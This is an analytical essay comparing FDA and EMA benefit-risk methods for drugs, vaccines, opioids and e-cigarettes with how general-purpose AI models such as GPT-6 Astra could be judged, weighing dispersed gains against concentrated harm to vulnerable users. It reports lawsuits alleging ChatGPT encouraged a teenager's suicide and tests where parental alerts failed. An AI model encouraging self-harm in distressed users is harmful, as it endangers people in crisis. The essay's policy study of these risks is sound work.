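# Weighing the Widespread Benefits of General-Purpose AI Models Against Harms That Fall on a Few

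## How drug regulators weigh benefits and risks, and what is different about general-purpose models

Before a medicine goes on sale, drug regulators use a structured process called benefit-risk assessment to decide whether its benefits outweigh its risks. They revisit that decision while the medicine stays on the market. Some proposals would have a regulator judge AI in a similar way, including general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies release without one defined use. But the patients who stand to gain from a drug are usually the same patients it may harm. A general-purpose model can speed up science and save time for millions of people, while its gravest harms fall on a small group who may see little of that gain.

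GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, helps mathematicians with proofs, and OpenAI also expects it to answer teenagers who hint at suicide. In its launch post, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and wrote that the model had helped to solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers its tests on conversations about self-harm and its stricter rules for users under 18.

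Such conversations are a small share of use, but many people have them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. The figure counts people at risk, not people whom the chatbot harmed, and the conversations may have helped some of them. Several families believe the chatbot did harm. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. In October 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.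 These are allegations, and even if courts uphold all of them, they will not show how often such harm occurs.

The gains in this case are a dispersed benefit, meaning they are spread over very many people and are usually small for each. The deaths, if the model contributed to them, are a concentrated harm, which is a severe loss to a small number of people. Vulnerable users are most at risk of this harm, for example because of their age or a mental illness.

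### The FDA's legal standard and framework

Before a new drug can go on sale in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find it safe and effective under the conditions that its label prescribes, recommends or suggests. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets this test, and *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the FDA's guidance for drug companies, explains how the agency applies it. Effectiveness requires "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its maker claims. Because any drug can harm someone, a company shows that its drug is safe by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks.

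The FDA finds a drug safe only for the condition and group of patients stated on its label. It calls this group the intended population. To approve the drug, reviewers must know enough about its benefits and risks to describe them properly, and they must conclude that the benefits to the intended population will outweigh the risks.

Congress required the agency to use a structured framework to reach these findings, and added that the framework does not change the criteria for approval. The resulting framework is a table with four rows and a closing summary. In each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another.

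The first row, analysis of condition, covers how severe the disease is and how it affects patients. The second, current treatment options, covers what already works, for whom, and where it falls short. These two rows give the context for judging the product, and that context can determine the decision. The FDA may accept a serious toxicity in a drug for patients who have run out of treatments, but it is likely to tolerate much less in a preventive medicine for healthy people. In the third row, benefit, reviewers enter the size of the effect, how long it lasts, whether it matters to patients, and how it varies, since a modest average can hide a few patients who do very well. The last row, risk and risk management, covers how severe, frequent, reversible and predictable each harm is. It also covers what might reduce the harm, such as a boxed warning on the label or a risk evaluation and mitigation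 strategy, a safety programme that the FDA can require for a particular drug. The summary then brings the four rows together.

Every row includes uncertainty because no trial removes it. Rare harms are the hardest to measure. If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a given reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, a drug taken by a million people would injure 1,000 of them. The FDA can require more data before or after approval. It can also accept more uncertainty where the need is greater, for instance by allowing smaller trials for serious rare diseases, but it always requires substantial evidence.

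The framework produces no score and contains no weights or rule for trading one outcome against another. The FDA says the assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment". Companies may submit analyses that combine benefits and risks in a single calculation. These can inform the decision but do not determine it, and the agency considers them typically not useful in isolation. Two careful reviewers could therefore fill in identical rows and still disagree about the summary. Each must write down which evidence mattered and why, so that a third person can see where their reasoning differs.

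European regulators arrived at a similar position. A working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended a "structured and mainly qualitative approach", and since 2015 the agency's assessment reports on new medicines have included an effects table. The table lists the few favourable and unfavourable effects that drive the decision, with a definition and unit for each, the results in the treated and control groups, and a note on the strength of the evidence. *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table* (Kouroumalis, 2017) reproduces the first table the agency published, for the cancer drug lenvatinib. The median time until the disease progressed or the patient died rose from 3.6 months on placebo to 18.3 months on the drug. Severe high blood pressure rose from 3.8% of patients to 42.9%, and 2.3% of the 261 treated patients, or about six people, died from side effects.

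In the EMA's pilot, Kouroumalis reported, assessors mostly agreed that the table made the reasoning clearer, but some objected that each assessor chose which effects to include and that the table did not reflect how the agency's committee interpreted the data. Uncertainty is even harder to record in a standard form. *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment* (2025), a study by researchers at the EMA and several other institutions, counted 263 uncertainties in the agency's reports on 64 cancer drugs. Reviewers had described them inconsistently, with some naming the missing evidence, others its consequence, and others the remedy.

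### When a drug helps some patients and harms others

Lenvatinib also affected patients unevenly, since most survived the treatment and six did not. But all of them had the cancer and stood to gain time, and presumably no one could have predicted which six would die. The FDA has other tools for cases where the difference between patients can be seen in advance.

The FDA's most important way to improve a drug's balance of benefits and risks is to narrow the indication, the use for which the drug is labelled. If the benefits do not outweigh the risks across all patients with a disease but do so in a subgroup, the FDA can approve the drug for that subgroup alone, which may be defined by age, severity of disease, genetics or medical history. Reviewers also ask whether the patients most likely to suffer serious harm are the ones most likely to benefit. Narrowing can turn an unfavourable balance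 into a favourable one if they are different people, but it achieves little if they are the same, because it removes the benefit along with the harm. The agency may also settle on a lower dose, or take into account that patients can tell early whether a drug is helping them and stop if it is not.

Regulators can limit a drug to the patients for whom its benefits outweigh its risks only if those patients can be identified in advance. Otherwise, the FDA judges the drug for the patient population as a whole, and it acknowledges that its judgment can conflict with those of individual patients. A patient with few options may accept a risk that the agency considers too high for the group. The FDA will still refuse the drug if it expects more harm than good overall, for example because the risk is significant, most patients would gain little, and no test or medical history identifies those who would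 gain more.

In the FDA's example, an individual loses access to something he or she wants. With a general-purpose model, the more worrying case is the opposite one, in which the benefits outweigh the harms overall, perhaps by a wide margin, but a minority of people are harmed. A judgment about the population as a whole does not prevent this. In drug regulation, much of the protection for such a minority comes from narrowing a drug's approved uses, along with warnings and monitoring. Similar protection for AI users depends heavily on whether a company can identify those who are vulnerable.

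An AI company can roughly identify which users are minors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company moves users into a separate teen version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A mental health crisis is much harder to detect. In a post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A crisis can also come and go, unlike a genetic variant, which a laboratory needs to test for only once.

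### What the method presupposes

The FDA's procedure works because several conditions are already in place when a drug reaches its reviewers: a defined use, an intended population that both benefits from the drug and bears its risks, a prescriber, informed consent, and trials before sale. General-purpose models meet only some of these conditions, and those only partly.

The condition that general-purpose models most clearly fail is having a defined use. The European Union's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", which is close to the opposite of a drug's indication. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* how this makes such models harder to evaluate and regulate. Evaluators of a system that does one job, such as screening job applicants, have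 an obvious target and a limited range of inputs to test. With a general-purpose model they have neither, so they test broad capabilities such as reasoning, and the scores are often only weakly linked to performance on real tasks. Regulators who make rules for the model itself have little to base them on except technical features such as size and the computing power spent on training, because the model's many uses have little else in common. These features are poor proxies for harm, so Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and impacts instead.

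That advice helps to a point, because ChatGPT for Teens has a narrower purpose than GPT-6 Astra and a regulator could say something definite about its intended users. But a teenager can still type anything into it. Some of the teenager's protection also comes from the model rather than the product, since OpenAI built its rules for under-18s into Astra's training. An assessor who looked only at the product would miss a decision that affects every service built on the model. Doctors also prescribe drugs for uses that aren't on the label, but those drugs have already been assessed for another use, whereas a general-purpose model has no assessed use to start from.

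Whether the people who gain are also the people at risk depends on which gains one counts. Nearly a third of American teenagers use a chatbot daily, according to a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers reported in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. OpenAI reported in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. This is the company's own figure, from a post arguing for teenage access, and it measures use rather than learning. Still, it suggests that many vulnerable users get something from the product, and a student who revises algebra with it may also turn to it in distress. The drug model fits to the extent that the same people benefit and bear the risk.

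By default, the FDA compares benefits and risks for the same group of people, though it looks beyond patients for certain products, including vaccines and opioids. This approach doesn't fit general-purpose models when the gains come from research. A new proof or a better drug mostly benefits people who don't share the risk that the model poses to a teenager in crisis. If an assessor counts those gains, the model has no single intended population in the FDA's sense, but leaving them out removes much of the case for the model.

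The FDA also relies on doctors and other prescribers. It judges a drug for the average case, while prescribers judge whether it suits a particular patient, watch for side effects and stop the treatment if it goes wrong. Chatbot users have no equivalent of a prescriber. Nonprescription medicines are sold without one too, but their uses are few and simple enough for a buyer to follow the label. OpenAI's nearest substitute is a combination of automated checks and alerts to parents, and the evidence on the alerts is not encouraging. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived.

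OpenAI disputes the test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting, a spokesperson said that the alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the assessment, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI's objection may explain some of the missing alerts. But even by its account, a teenager can talk about suicide for hours before the safeguard becomes active. An alert also comes after the conversation, whereas a prescriber sees the patient before the first dose.

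Consent to a drug also depends on its label. The FDA considers whether the label can explain the benefits and risks well enough for patients and doctors to make their own informed choice. Chatbot users have no comparable document, and the company could not easily write one because nobody knows how often the product harms its users. The users at greatest risk are also least able to give meaningful consent. A 14-year-old would need a parent to decide on a treatment, and someone in acute distress may be unable to weigh a warning. An adult who reads OpenAI's published evaluations before subscribing comes closer to informed consent, but few people are likely to do so.

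Developers test general-purpose models in some detail before release, but these tests measure different things than a clinical trial does. For its 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI ran the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated graders rated 91% of the responses as following the company's rules, against 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared responses by hand found 52% fewer undesirable answers than from the older GPT-4o. These are real improvements in what the model writes, but no one recorded what happened to a person afterwards, whereas the lenvatinib trial counted deaths among people who took the drug and people who did not.

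The scores also do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that its models were likely to get wrong. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as crisis lines 9% of the time, but that figure appears to come from the 91% score on this deliberately hard test. The OpenAI system card for Astra includes a similar caution about its tests for users under 18. A trial would also have to keep up with changes to the product, whereas a drug remains the same molecule from its first trial to the pharmacy shelf. OpenAI measured its 2025 improvements against a version of GPT-5 that it had released on 15 August that year, and by late October that version was no longer the default.

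## Deciding whose benefits and harms count: opioids, vaccines and tobacco

Anyone weighing a product's benefits against its harms must first decide whose benefits and harms to count. For most drugs, the FDA considers the patients described on the label. Opioid painkillers, vaccines and tobacco products are harder cases because they can also affect other people. A teenager may swallow an opioid prescribed to a parent, a vaccinated person may protect a neighbour, and an e-cigarette that helps one person stop smoking may give a 15-year-old a nicotine habit. Regulators have handled these products in different ways, with different results.

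### Opioids and people who have no prescription

The FDA protected people outside a drug's intended population before it had a general policy on them. In 2009 it received reports of serious side effects in children who had touched the skin of adults using testosterone gel. Some of the adults had not followed the instructions, but the FDA still made manufacturers add a boxed warning and run a safety programme with clearer directions. This was the first such programme the FDA had required only to protect third parties, according to *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine.

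Two years later the agency again considered harms from use that the label doesn't describe, when it asked manufacturers to limit the paracetamol (acetaminophen) in each dose of prescription painkillers to 325 milligrams. Part of its case was that overdoses caused an estimated 56,000 emergency visits, 26,000 hospital admissions and 456 deaths a year.

Opioids raise the same problem on a much larger scale, since prescribed tablets also reach relatives and buyers on the illegal market, and some people who misuse them go on to heroin. The FDA asked the National Academies for advice in 2016, and the committee told it to consider these wider effects in every decision about opioids. The agency would list all the outcomes that matter to public health, estimate each one as far as the data allowed, and then combine them, ideally in a single unit such as the quality-adjusted life year, which reflects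 both how long and how well people live.

To record such decisions, the committee added rows to the FDA's benefit-risk table for the families of patients, for society as a whole, and for the chance that the drug will reach people without a prescription. Another new row covers the drug's effect on the use of other opioids and illegal drugs, because one opioid can replace another. As an extreme example, the committee said it might be excellent policy to approve an opioid that causes 500 overdose deaths a year if it cuts deaths from all other opioids by 5,000. The drug's marginal effect, meaning the change from what would have happened without it, would be 4,500 fewer deaths.

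That sum does not show how the harm is distributed, since the 500 may not be people who would otherwise have been among the 5,000. The committee warned that the best policy for the country as a whole might create "unacceptable problems" in states or regions that are more vulnerable because of poverty, unemployment or established trafficking routes. It applied the same reasoning to pregnant women and to people with mental illness. But it proposed no threshold at which harm to such a group should outweigh a national gain.

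The FDA took up much of this advice in a draft guidance for drug companies, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019). Because opioid misuse is so widespread, the agency looks beyond the labelled use to the risks of misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose for "both patients and nonpatients". Nonpatients include visitors and members of the patient's household, such as children and teenagers. Reviewers therefore ask about details unrelated to pain relief, such as whether a tablet's size, colour or flavour makes a small child more likely to swallow it.

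The FDA also asks companies to discuss groups for whom an opioid's harms may outweigh its benefits, even if the benefits are greater overall. It names adolescents and patients with mental health or substance use disorders, and asks how the company would reduce the risk to them. It compares the wider effects of a new opioid with those of painkillers already on sale, although the law does not require a new drug to be better than existing ones.

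The guidance is still a draft. Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, urged the agency to finish it. The page for FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026) is now dated May 2026, but the document is still marked "Not for implementation". The agency describes the guidance's purpose in the same words as in 2019. The details may still have changed, especially as the FDA revised a related draft, *Non-Opioid Analgesics for Acute Pain* (2026), in the same month.

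### Opana ER and Zohydro ER

The clearest case of the FDA putting non-patients ahead of patients involved Opana ER, a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone. The agency approved it in 2006 for moderate to severe pain that needs around-the-clock treatment. People were crushing and snorting the tablets, so in 2012 the manufacturer, Endo, replaced them with a version meant to be hard to crush or dissolve. The FDA approved the new version but did not let Endo describe it as deterring abuse, because the data did not show that it would.

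Many people who misused the drug then switched from snorting to injecting. According to Brillient Corporation, this was especially dangerous with the new tablets because they took a large volume of liquid to dissolve, wore off quickly and so had to be injected often, and were expensive. People shared pills and injecting equipment, and HIV and hepatitis C spread among them. Some also developed a serious blood disorder.

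In March 2017 the FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of reformulated Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. Those in the minority pointed out that it remained an important painkiller for patients who took it as prescribed. The majority could accept this and still vote against the drug, because they were concerned about illness and death among people who misused it. That June, FDA (2017) asked Endo to stop selling it, the first time the agency had sought to remove an opioid painkiller because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo complied, and patients who had used the drug safely lost access to it because other people were injecting it.

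Their loss was probably limited because other opioids were available. The FDA had asked its advisers to judge Opana ER relative to other oxymorphone products and to consider what people might use instead. The case for withdrawal would have been much weaker if Opana ER had been the only drug that worked for some patients.

Four years earlier, the FDA had decided a similar conflict the other way. Zohydro ER was a long-acting hydrocodone capsule with no features to deter abuse. In December 2012 the agency's advisers agreed that the company had met the standards for efficacy and safety, but voted 11 to 2 against approval because they feared misuse. The FDA acknowledged their concerns but approved the drug in October 2013, concluding that the benefits outweighed the risks for patients who would be "properly, thoughtfully and carefully prescribed" it. The attorneys general of 28 states wrote to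 object.

The FDA's approach had changed by 2017, but the evidence was different too. The advisers on Zohydro ER were predicting misuse of a drug that nobody could yet buy, whereas the agency had an actual outbreak to consider with Opana ER. It was still slow to act, even though public health officials had linked Opana ER to the blood disorder in 2013 and to the HIV and hepatitis C outbreaks by 2015. The reviewers at Brillient Corporation think a clear written policy might have helped the agency move sooner. In 2018 Congress removed some of the legal doubt by expressly recognising that the FDA may consider misuse and abuse when it approves or withdraws controlled substances.

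Counting people a drug's label doesn't cover also changes how one judges a safeguard. OxyContin, the best-known prescription opioid, got its own crush-resistant version in 2010. When the FDA's advisers reviewed the results ten years later, they voted 20 to 7 that the new version had reduced snorting, injecting and other misuse by routes other than swallowing. But they found no convincing evidence that it had reduced overall misuse of OxyContin (26 to 2) or overdoses (26 to 1). Some studies suggest that people switched to heroin, although FDA researchers found no evidence of this. An assessor who counted only injuries from OxyContin tablets could have recorded a success even if the same people were dying from heroin.

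### A vaccine whose benefits depend on age and infection rates

Vaccines usually benefit people other than the recipient, because a vaccinated person is less likely to pass on an infection. The National Academies list vaccine approvals among the decisions in which the FDA has considered the wider public. But vaccines also go to healthy people, who have less to gain than a sick patient. If a vaccine has a rare and serious side effect, it may injure people whom the disease would barely have harmed.

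European regulators faced this problem in April 2021, after reports of unusual blood clots with low platelets in people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, Vaxzevria. The European health commissioner asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to review the vaccine again. The EMA's *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021) compares the clots with the hospital admissions, intensive care admissions and deaths from COVID-19 that vaccination would prevent in each age group, assuming that the vaccine was 80% effective over four months.

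The committee also repeated the comparison at infection rates of 55, 401 and 886 new cases per 100,000 people a month. These were the actual rates in Europe in September 2020, March 2021 and January 2021 respectively, according to the EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine*. The highest rate is about 16 times the lowest, so if nothing else changes, a person vaccinated at the January rate avoids about 16 times as much illness as one vaccinated at the September rate, for the same risk of a clot. The EMA had to correct its annex because an earlier version had labelled the monthly rates as daily ones, which would make infections look about thirty times as frequent.

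The vaccine's benefits rose with age and with the infection rate, so its balance of benefits and harms was quite different for a 25-year-old in a month with few infections than for a 75-year-old at the peak of a wave. The EMA left governments to decide how to use this information. In Britain, which was outside the EMA's jurisdiction, the government's vaccine advisers recommended in April 2021 that healthy adults under 30 get a different vaccine where possible, and in May they raised the age to 40.

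The EMA's comparison did not count infections that vaccinated people would otherwise have passed to others. Counting them would have strengthened the case for vaccinating young adults, but a 25-year-old would then be accepting a small risk of a dangerous clot partly to protect older people. Many would do so willingly, and a government may be justified in asking them to. Still, this differs from asking them to get vaccinated for their own health, and a regulator that calculates the personal benefits and risks separately lets people see which request they are facing.

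### Tobacco and the population as a whole

Of the three, tobacco law counts benefits and harms most broadly. Cigarettes cannot meet the requirement that drugs be safe and effective, so Congress wrote a separate test when it gave the FDA power over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show that this would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA judges this by the risks and benefits to "the population as a whole", including both users and non-users of tobacco. It must consider whether the product makes existing users more or less likely to stop and non-users more or less likely to start.

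For e-cigarettes, this mostly means weighing the benefit to adult smokers who switch against the harm to young people who take up nicotine. Suppose that switching completely spares a smoker ten times as much harm as a new young user incurs. A product that attracted 100,000 teenagers would then do more good than harm only if it caused more than 10,000 smokers to switch completely. Both counts should be relative to what would have happened without the product. A smoker who would have quit anyway adds nothing to the benefit, and a teenager who would otherwise have smoked cigarettes may be better off. Smokers who vape without giving up cigarettes may gain little.

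The FDA does not publish a ratio of this kind, but its October 2021 decisions on Vuse Solo, an e-cigarette made by R.J. Reynolds, show how it reasons. It authorised the device with tobacco-flavoured cartridges, the first e-cigarette to pass the test, and on the same day refused ten other flavoured Vuse Solo products. The agency knew that teenagers used the brand. In that year's national survey, 11.3% of high school students vaped, or about 1.7 million. About 10% of them, or roughly 170,000, named Vuse as their usual brand, though that figure covers every Vuse device, not only the Solo.

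The FDA nevertheless concluded that the potential benefit to smokers who switched or cut down substantially would outweigh the risk to young people, provided the company followed marketing restrictions. It noted that most young people start with flavours such as fruit, sweets or mint. Peter Lurie, president of the consumer group CSPI, points out that the agency also said it would stop sales if it found that people who had never smoked were using the products. When the FDA announced the authorisation, it did not say how many smokers it expected to switch.

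The FDA based the ten refusals on a comparison between flavours. Earlier that year, in its first refusals of flavoured e-cigarettes, it had said that more than 80% of vapers aged 12 to 17 used a flavoured product. Because flavours attract the young, the agency wanted evidence that a flavoured product helps adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one does. If both help smokers equally, the flavour adds a risk to teenagers without any extra benefit for adults. The FDA can still authorise flavoured products under this reasoning, and in June 2024 it authorised menthol e-cigarettes from NJOY after the company showed that they benefited adult smokers more than its tobacco-flavoured products did.

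Courts have since reviewed both how the FDA weighs benefits against harms and what evidence it demands. In *Fontem v. FDA* (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the agency's refusal to authorise flavoured myblu e-cigarettes, but set aside its refusal of those the judges called unflavoured. For the unflavoured products, the FDA had listed gaps in the company's technical data without weighing them against the possible benefits to smokers. The court held that the agency must consider that trade-off when it makes a judgment about public health, and that listing deficiencies is not enough.

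*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) concerned companies whose dessert- and fruit-flavoured e-cigarette liquids the FDA had refused to authorise. The companies argued that the agency had unfairly changed its requirements after telling applicants what evidence to submit. A lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that finding. It sent back the narrower question of whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans had made any difference. The ruling leaves the agency free to require strong evidence about flavours, but does not set how many adult smokers must benefit for each young person who starts vaping.

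The FDA's view of a product can also change as evidence arrives. In 2022 it refused to authorise products from Juul, the brand most closely associated with the surge in teenage vaping, because of gaps in the toxicology data. It withdrew that refusal in 2024 and authorised Juul's device with tobacco and menthol refills in July 2025.

Eric Lindblom, a lawyer who once directed policy at the FDA's tobacco centre, objects that the agency never says how much harm to young people it will accept. The Vuse decision supports his objection. The FDA authorised the product even though 170,000 teenagers preferred the brand, but it did not say whether 500,000 would have led it to refuse. A company therefore cannot tell in advance how close it is to refusal, and a parent who thinks the FDA accepted too much harm has no stated limit to challenge. In the agency's defence, any published number would rest on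 uncertain forecasts of who will switch and who will start, and companies might treat it as an allowance. But the FDA makes the trade-off whether or not it publishes a figure, and it could at least give a range.

### Harm to outsiders and benefit to outsiders

The opioid cases suggest that drug regulators count harm to outsiders more readily than benefit to outsiders. As Lurie notes for CSPI, the law on its face covers neither, because it is limited to the use on the label. In practice, the agency has gone beyond that use mostly to prevent harm.

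Its 2019 opioid draft follows this pattern. It considers benefits to "the patient using the drug as labeled" and covers other people under public health risks. The agency promises to consider positive effects on the public, but its examples are reductions in risk, such as a tablet that is harder to inject. The draft has no entry for, say, children whose parent can look after them again once the pain is under control. The National Academies had proposed a row for both benefits and risks to patients' families.

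Antibiotics for farm animals are an even stronger example. These drugs help animals grow, but they can also breed resistant bacteria that infect people. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it expected makers of new animal antibiotics to show "reasonable certainty of no harm to human health". If a maker can't show this, the farmer's gain from faster growth cannot make up for it.

But this pattern does not hold for all health regulation. For vaccines, the protection of others can count in a product's favour, and Lurie hopes the FDA will consider whether a vaccine helps a population reach herd immunity. The tobacco test treats gains and losses alike, whoever experiences them. The FDA can also consider harms to outsiders and still approve a drug, as it did with Zohydro ER.

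In all these cases, the benefits to outsiders that regulators count are health improvements closely tied to what the product does, namely fewer infections, fewer overdoses and less smoking. Regulators do not count added scientific knowledge or time saved as a benefit in any of the decisions.

There is a reasonable argument for giving harms to outsiders more weight than benefits to them. A child who touches testosterone gel did not agree to the exposure and gains nothing from it, so the case for protecting the child is simple. Counting benefits to outsiders is harder to justify, because if they could outweigh any harm to the patient, the FDA could approve a drug that was bad for the people who took it. But the committee's hypothetical opioid would prevent 4,500 more deaths a year than it caused, and a regulator who counted only the 500 deaths it caused would reject it.

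### Applying these rules to general-purpose models

Drug regulators do not usually count benefits like the scientific gains from a general-purpose model. An assessor who followed the opioid draft closely would record the harm to a teenager in crisis and to people whom a user attacks or defrauds with the model's help, but not the benefit to a patient who later receives a drug that the model helped to discover. This would bias the result against the model. Counting research gains while treating harm to non-users as somebody else's responsibility would bias the result in its favor.

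The tobacco test is a better starting point because it covers the whole population and allows for gains and losses on both sides. But it would be harder to apply to AI than to tobacco. An e-cigarette's main benefit and main harm both concern nicotine and smoking, so the FDA can compare them in terms of disease and addiction. A general-purpose model may produce a mathematical proof, save an office worker an hour and worsen a teenager's depression. A law requiring a regulator to consider the whole population would bring all three into the assessment without providing a way to compare them. Congress would also need to specify whether gains outside health count. With opioids, the FDA stretched an older law and Congress later confirmed part of its interpretation, which left companies and patients unsure of the rules for years.

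Even when everyone is counted, a severe harm to a few thousand people can go unnoticed in the total. The opioid framework guards against this by requiring a separate discussion of groups for whom the harms may outweigh the benefits. The groups the FDA names, adolescents and people with mental health disorders, are also those most at risk from chatbots. A similar requirement for AI would make a regulator examine the harm to these groups before approving a model, though the regulator would still have to decide whether that harm was acceptable.

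An AI regulator could go further, as the EMA did, and show how the balance for each group changes with circumstances. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the infection rate might be how easily a user can get help elsewhere. An adult with no access to a therapist may gain more from a supportive conversation than one who sees a therapist every week, but may also be in more danger if the conversation goes wrong. Unlike the EMA, an AI regulator could not yet fill in such a table with reliable numbers.

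The FDA's treatment of flavours may be the most practical thing to borrow. The agency could ask what a particular feature added for adults and how much it increased the risk for teenagers, without having to either ban e-cigarettes or accept everything a company put in them. A regulator could ask an AI company the same question about a feature that encourages long, intimate conversations. If adults get as much from the model without that feature, the company has little benefit to justify the added risk to vulnerable users. The model's contribution to mathematics would not help the company's case, because mathematicians could still use the model without the feature.

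Any such decision also needs an estimate of what people would do instead. Some teenagers who lose access to one chatbot will talk to a friend or a parent, while others will find a chatbot with weaker safeguards, much as people who could no longer snort Opana ER began to inject it. A company may exaggerate this danger to avoid restrictions, so a regulator should ask for evidence of where users go. Similarly, the FDA already asks opioid makers to study how people misuse comparable drugs, using surveys, emergency visits, calls to poison centres, internet forums and social media.

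## Measuring who gains and who is harmed

The evidence on general-purpose models comes from trials, company statistics, incident reports and lawsuits, which cover different effects on different people. An assessor can use a table to keep them apart. The EMA's effects table has a row for each effect of a drug. For a model that helps some people and harms others, a row for each group makes more sense. The columns hold the benefits to that group, the harms, the quality of the evidence, and the model's marginal effect.

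The rows should separate people whose gains or risks differ enough that a regulator might treat them differently. For a model like the one behind ChatGPT, six rows are enough: people who gain from research, adult users in general, adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, teenagers, people in a suicidal, psychotic or manic crisis, and people who never use the model. Some people fit several rows, so the assessor can avoid counting a death twice by entering it only in the row where the risk is highest and noting the overlap.

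At this stage, benefits and harms should stay in their own units, such as deaths, points on a depression scale or hours saved, because converting them into a common unit requires value judgments. Where data are missing, the assessor should write "unknown" and not zero, because a zero would count as proof of no effect in any later total. The evidence column should distinguish between randomised trials, comparisons between people who chose whether to use the product, and counts or individual allegations.

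### Gains in research and medicine

The mathematical proofs that GPT-6 Astra helped produce are already a benefit, because mathematicians can build on a proof as soon as someone has checked it. But a count of solved problems measures research output, not how much better off anyone is. Some proofs may lead to better software or engineering, while others will matter only to mathematicians.

The benefits of a new medicine are easier to value but take longer to arrive. In September 2026 the drug company Insilico Medicine announced that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval, which the lead investigator expects to take another three to four years if all goes well. An assessor should therefore record the drug as a possible future benefit, with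 a date and a probability, and exclude it from the present total. Insilico used specialised drug-discovery software, so even a successful trial would be weak evidence of what a general-purpose chatbot adds to medicine.

The most plentiful data on ordinary users are about use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a broader range of tasks, the longer they have it. This is some evidence of benefit, because people rarely keep returning to a tool that gives them nothing. But a person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot also uses it more often, so increased use alone could indicate either benefit or harm.

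### Gains to vulnerable users

The strongest evidence that a generative chatbot can help people with mental illness is a 2025 trial of Therabot, which Heinz and colleagues built specifically for therapy. An independent appraisal, National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, describes the trial and its weaknesses.

The researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to get access to Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list. On a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27, the average fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points on the waiting list, so the marginal effect was 3.5 points. Without the control group, the researchers might have attributed all 6.1 points to Therabot, although people on the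 waiting list improved by more than 40% as much without it. After eight weeks, the difference was 3.7 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

A fall of five points on the depression scale counts as a meaningful improvement. The Therabot group's average score fell by more than that, but the difference between its improvement and the waiting-list group's did not exceed five points. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can affect how people rate their own mood. They had volunteered for a trial of an AI therapist, and most had a university degree. About 27% were already receiving other treatment.

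The trial also had a safeguard that consumer chatbots lack. Staff reviewed all of Therabot's replies after it sent them, and intervened 28 times for 106 users, 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. At the same rate, the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT in one week would need more than 300,000 interventions over a similar period. The result therefore applies to a supervised therapy product, and an assessor cannot simply assume it holds for ChatGPT.

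Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, asked 60 adults to have nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT over three weeks about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 adults received no intervention and were told not to use any chatbot for psychological help. Scores on one depression scale fell 0.44 standard deviations more in the ChatGPT group, but the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, in well-being, or on a second depression scale.

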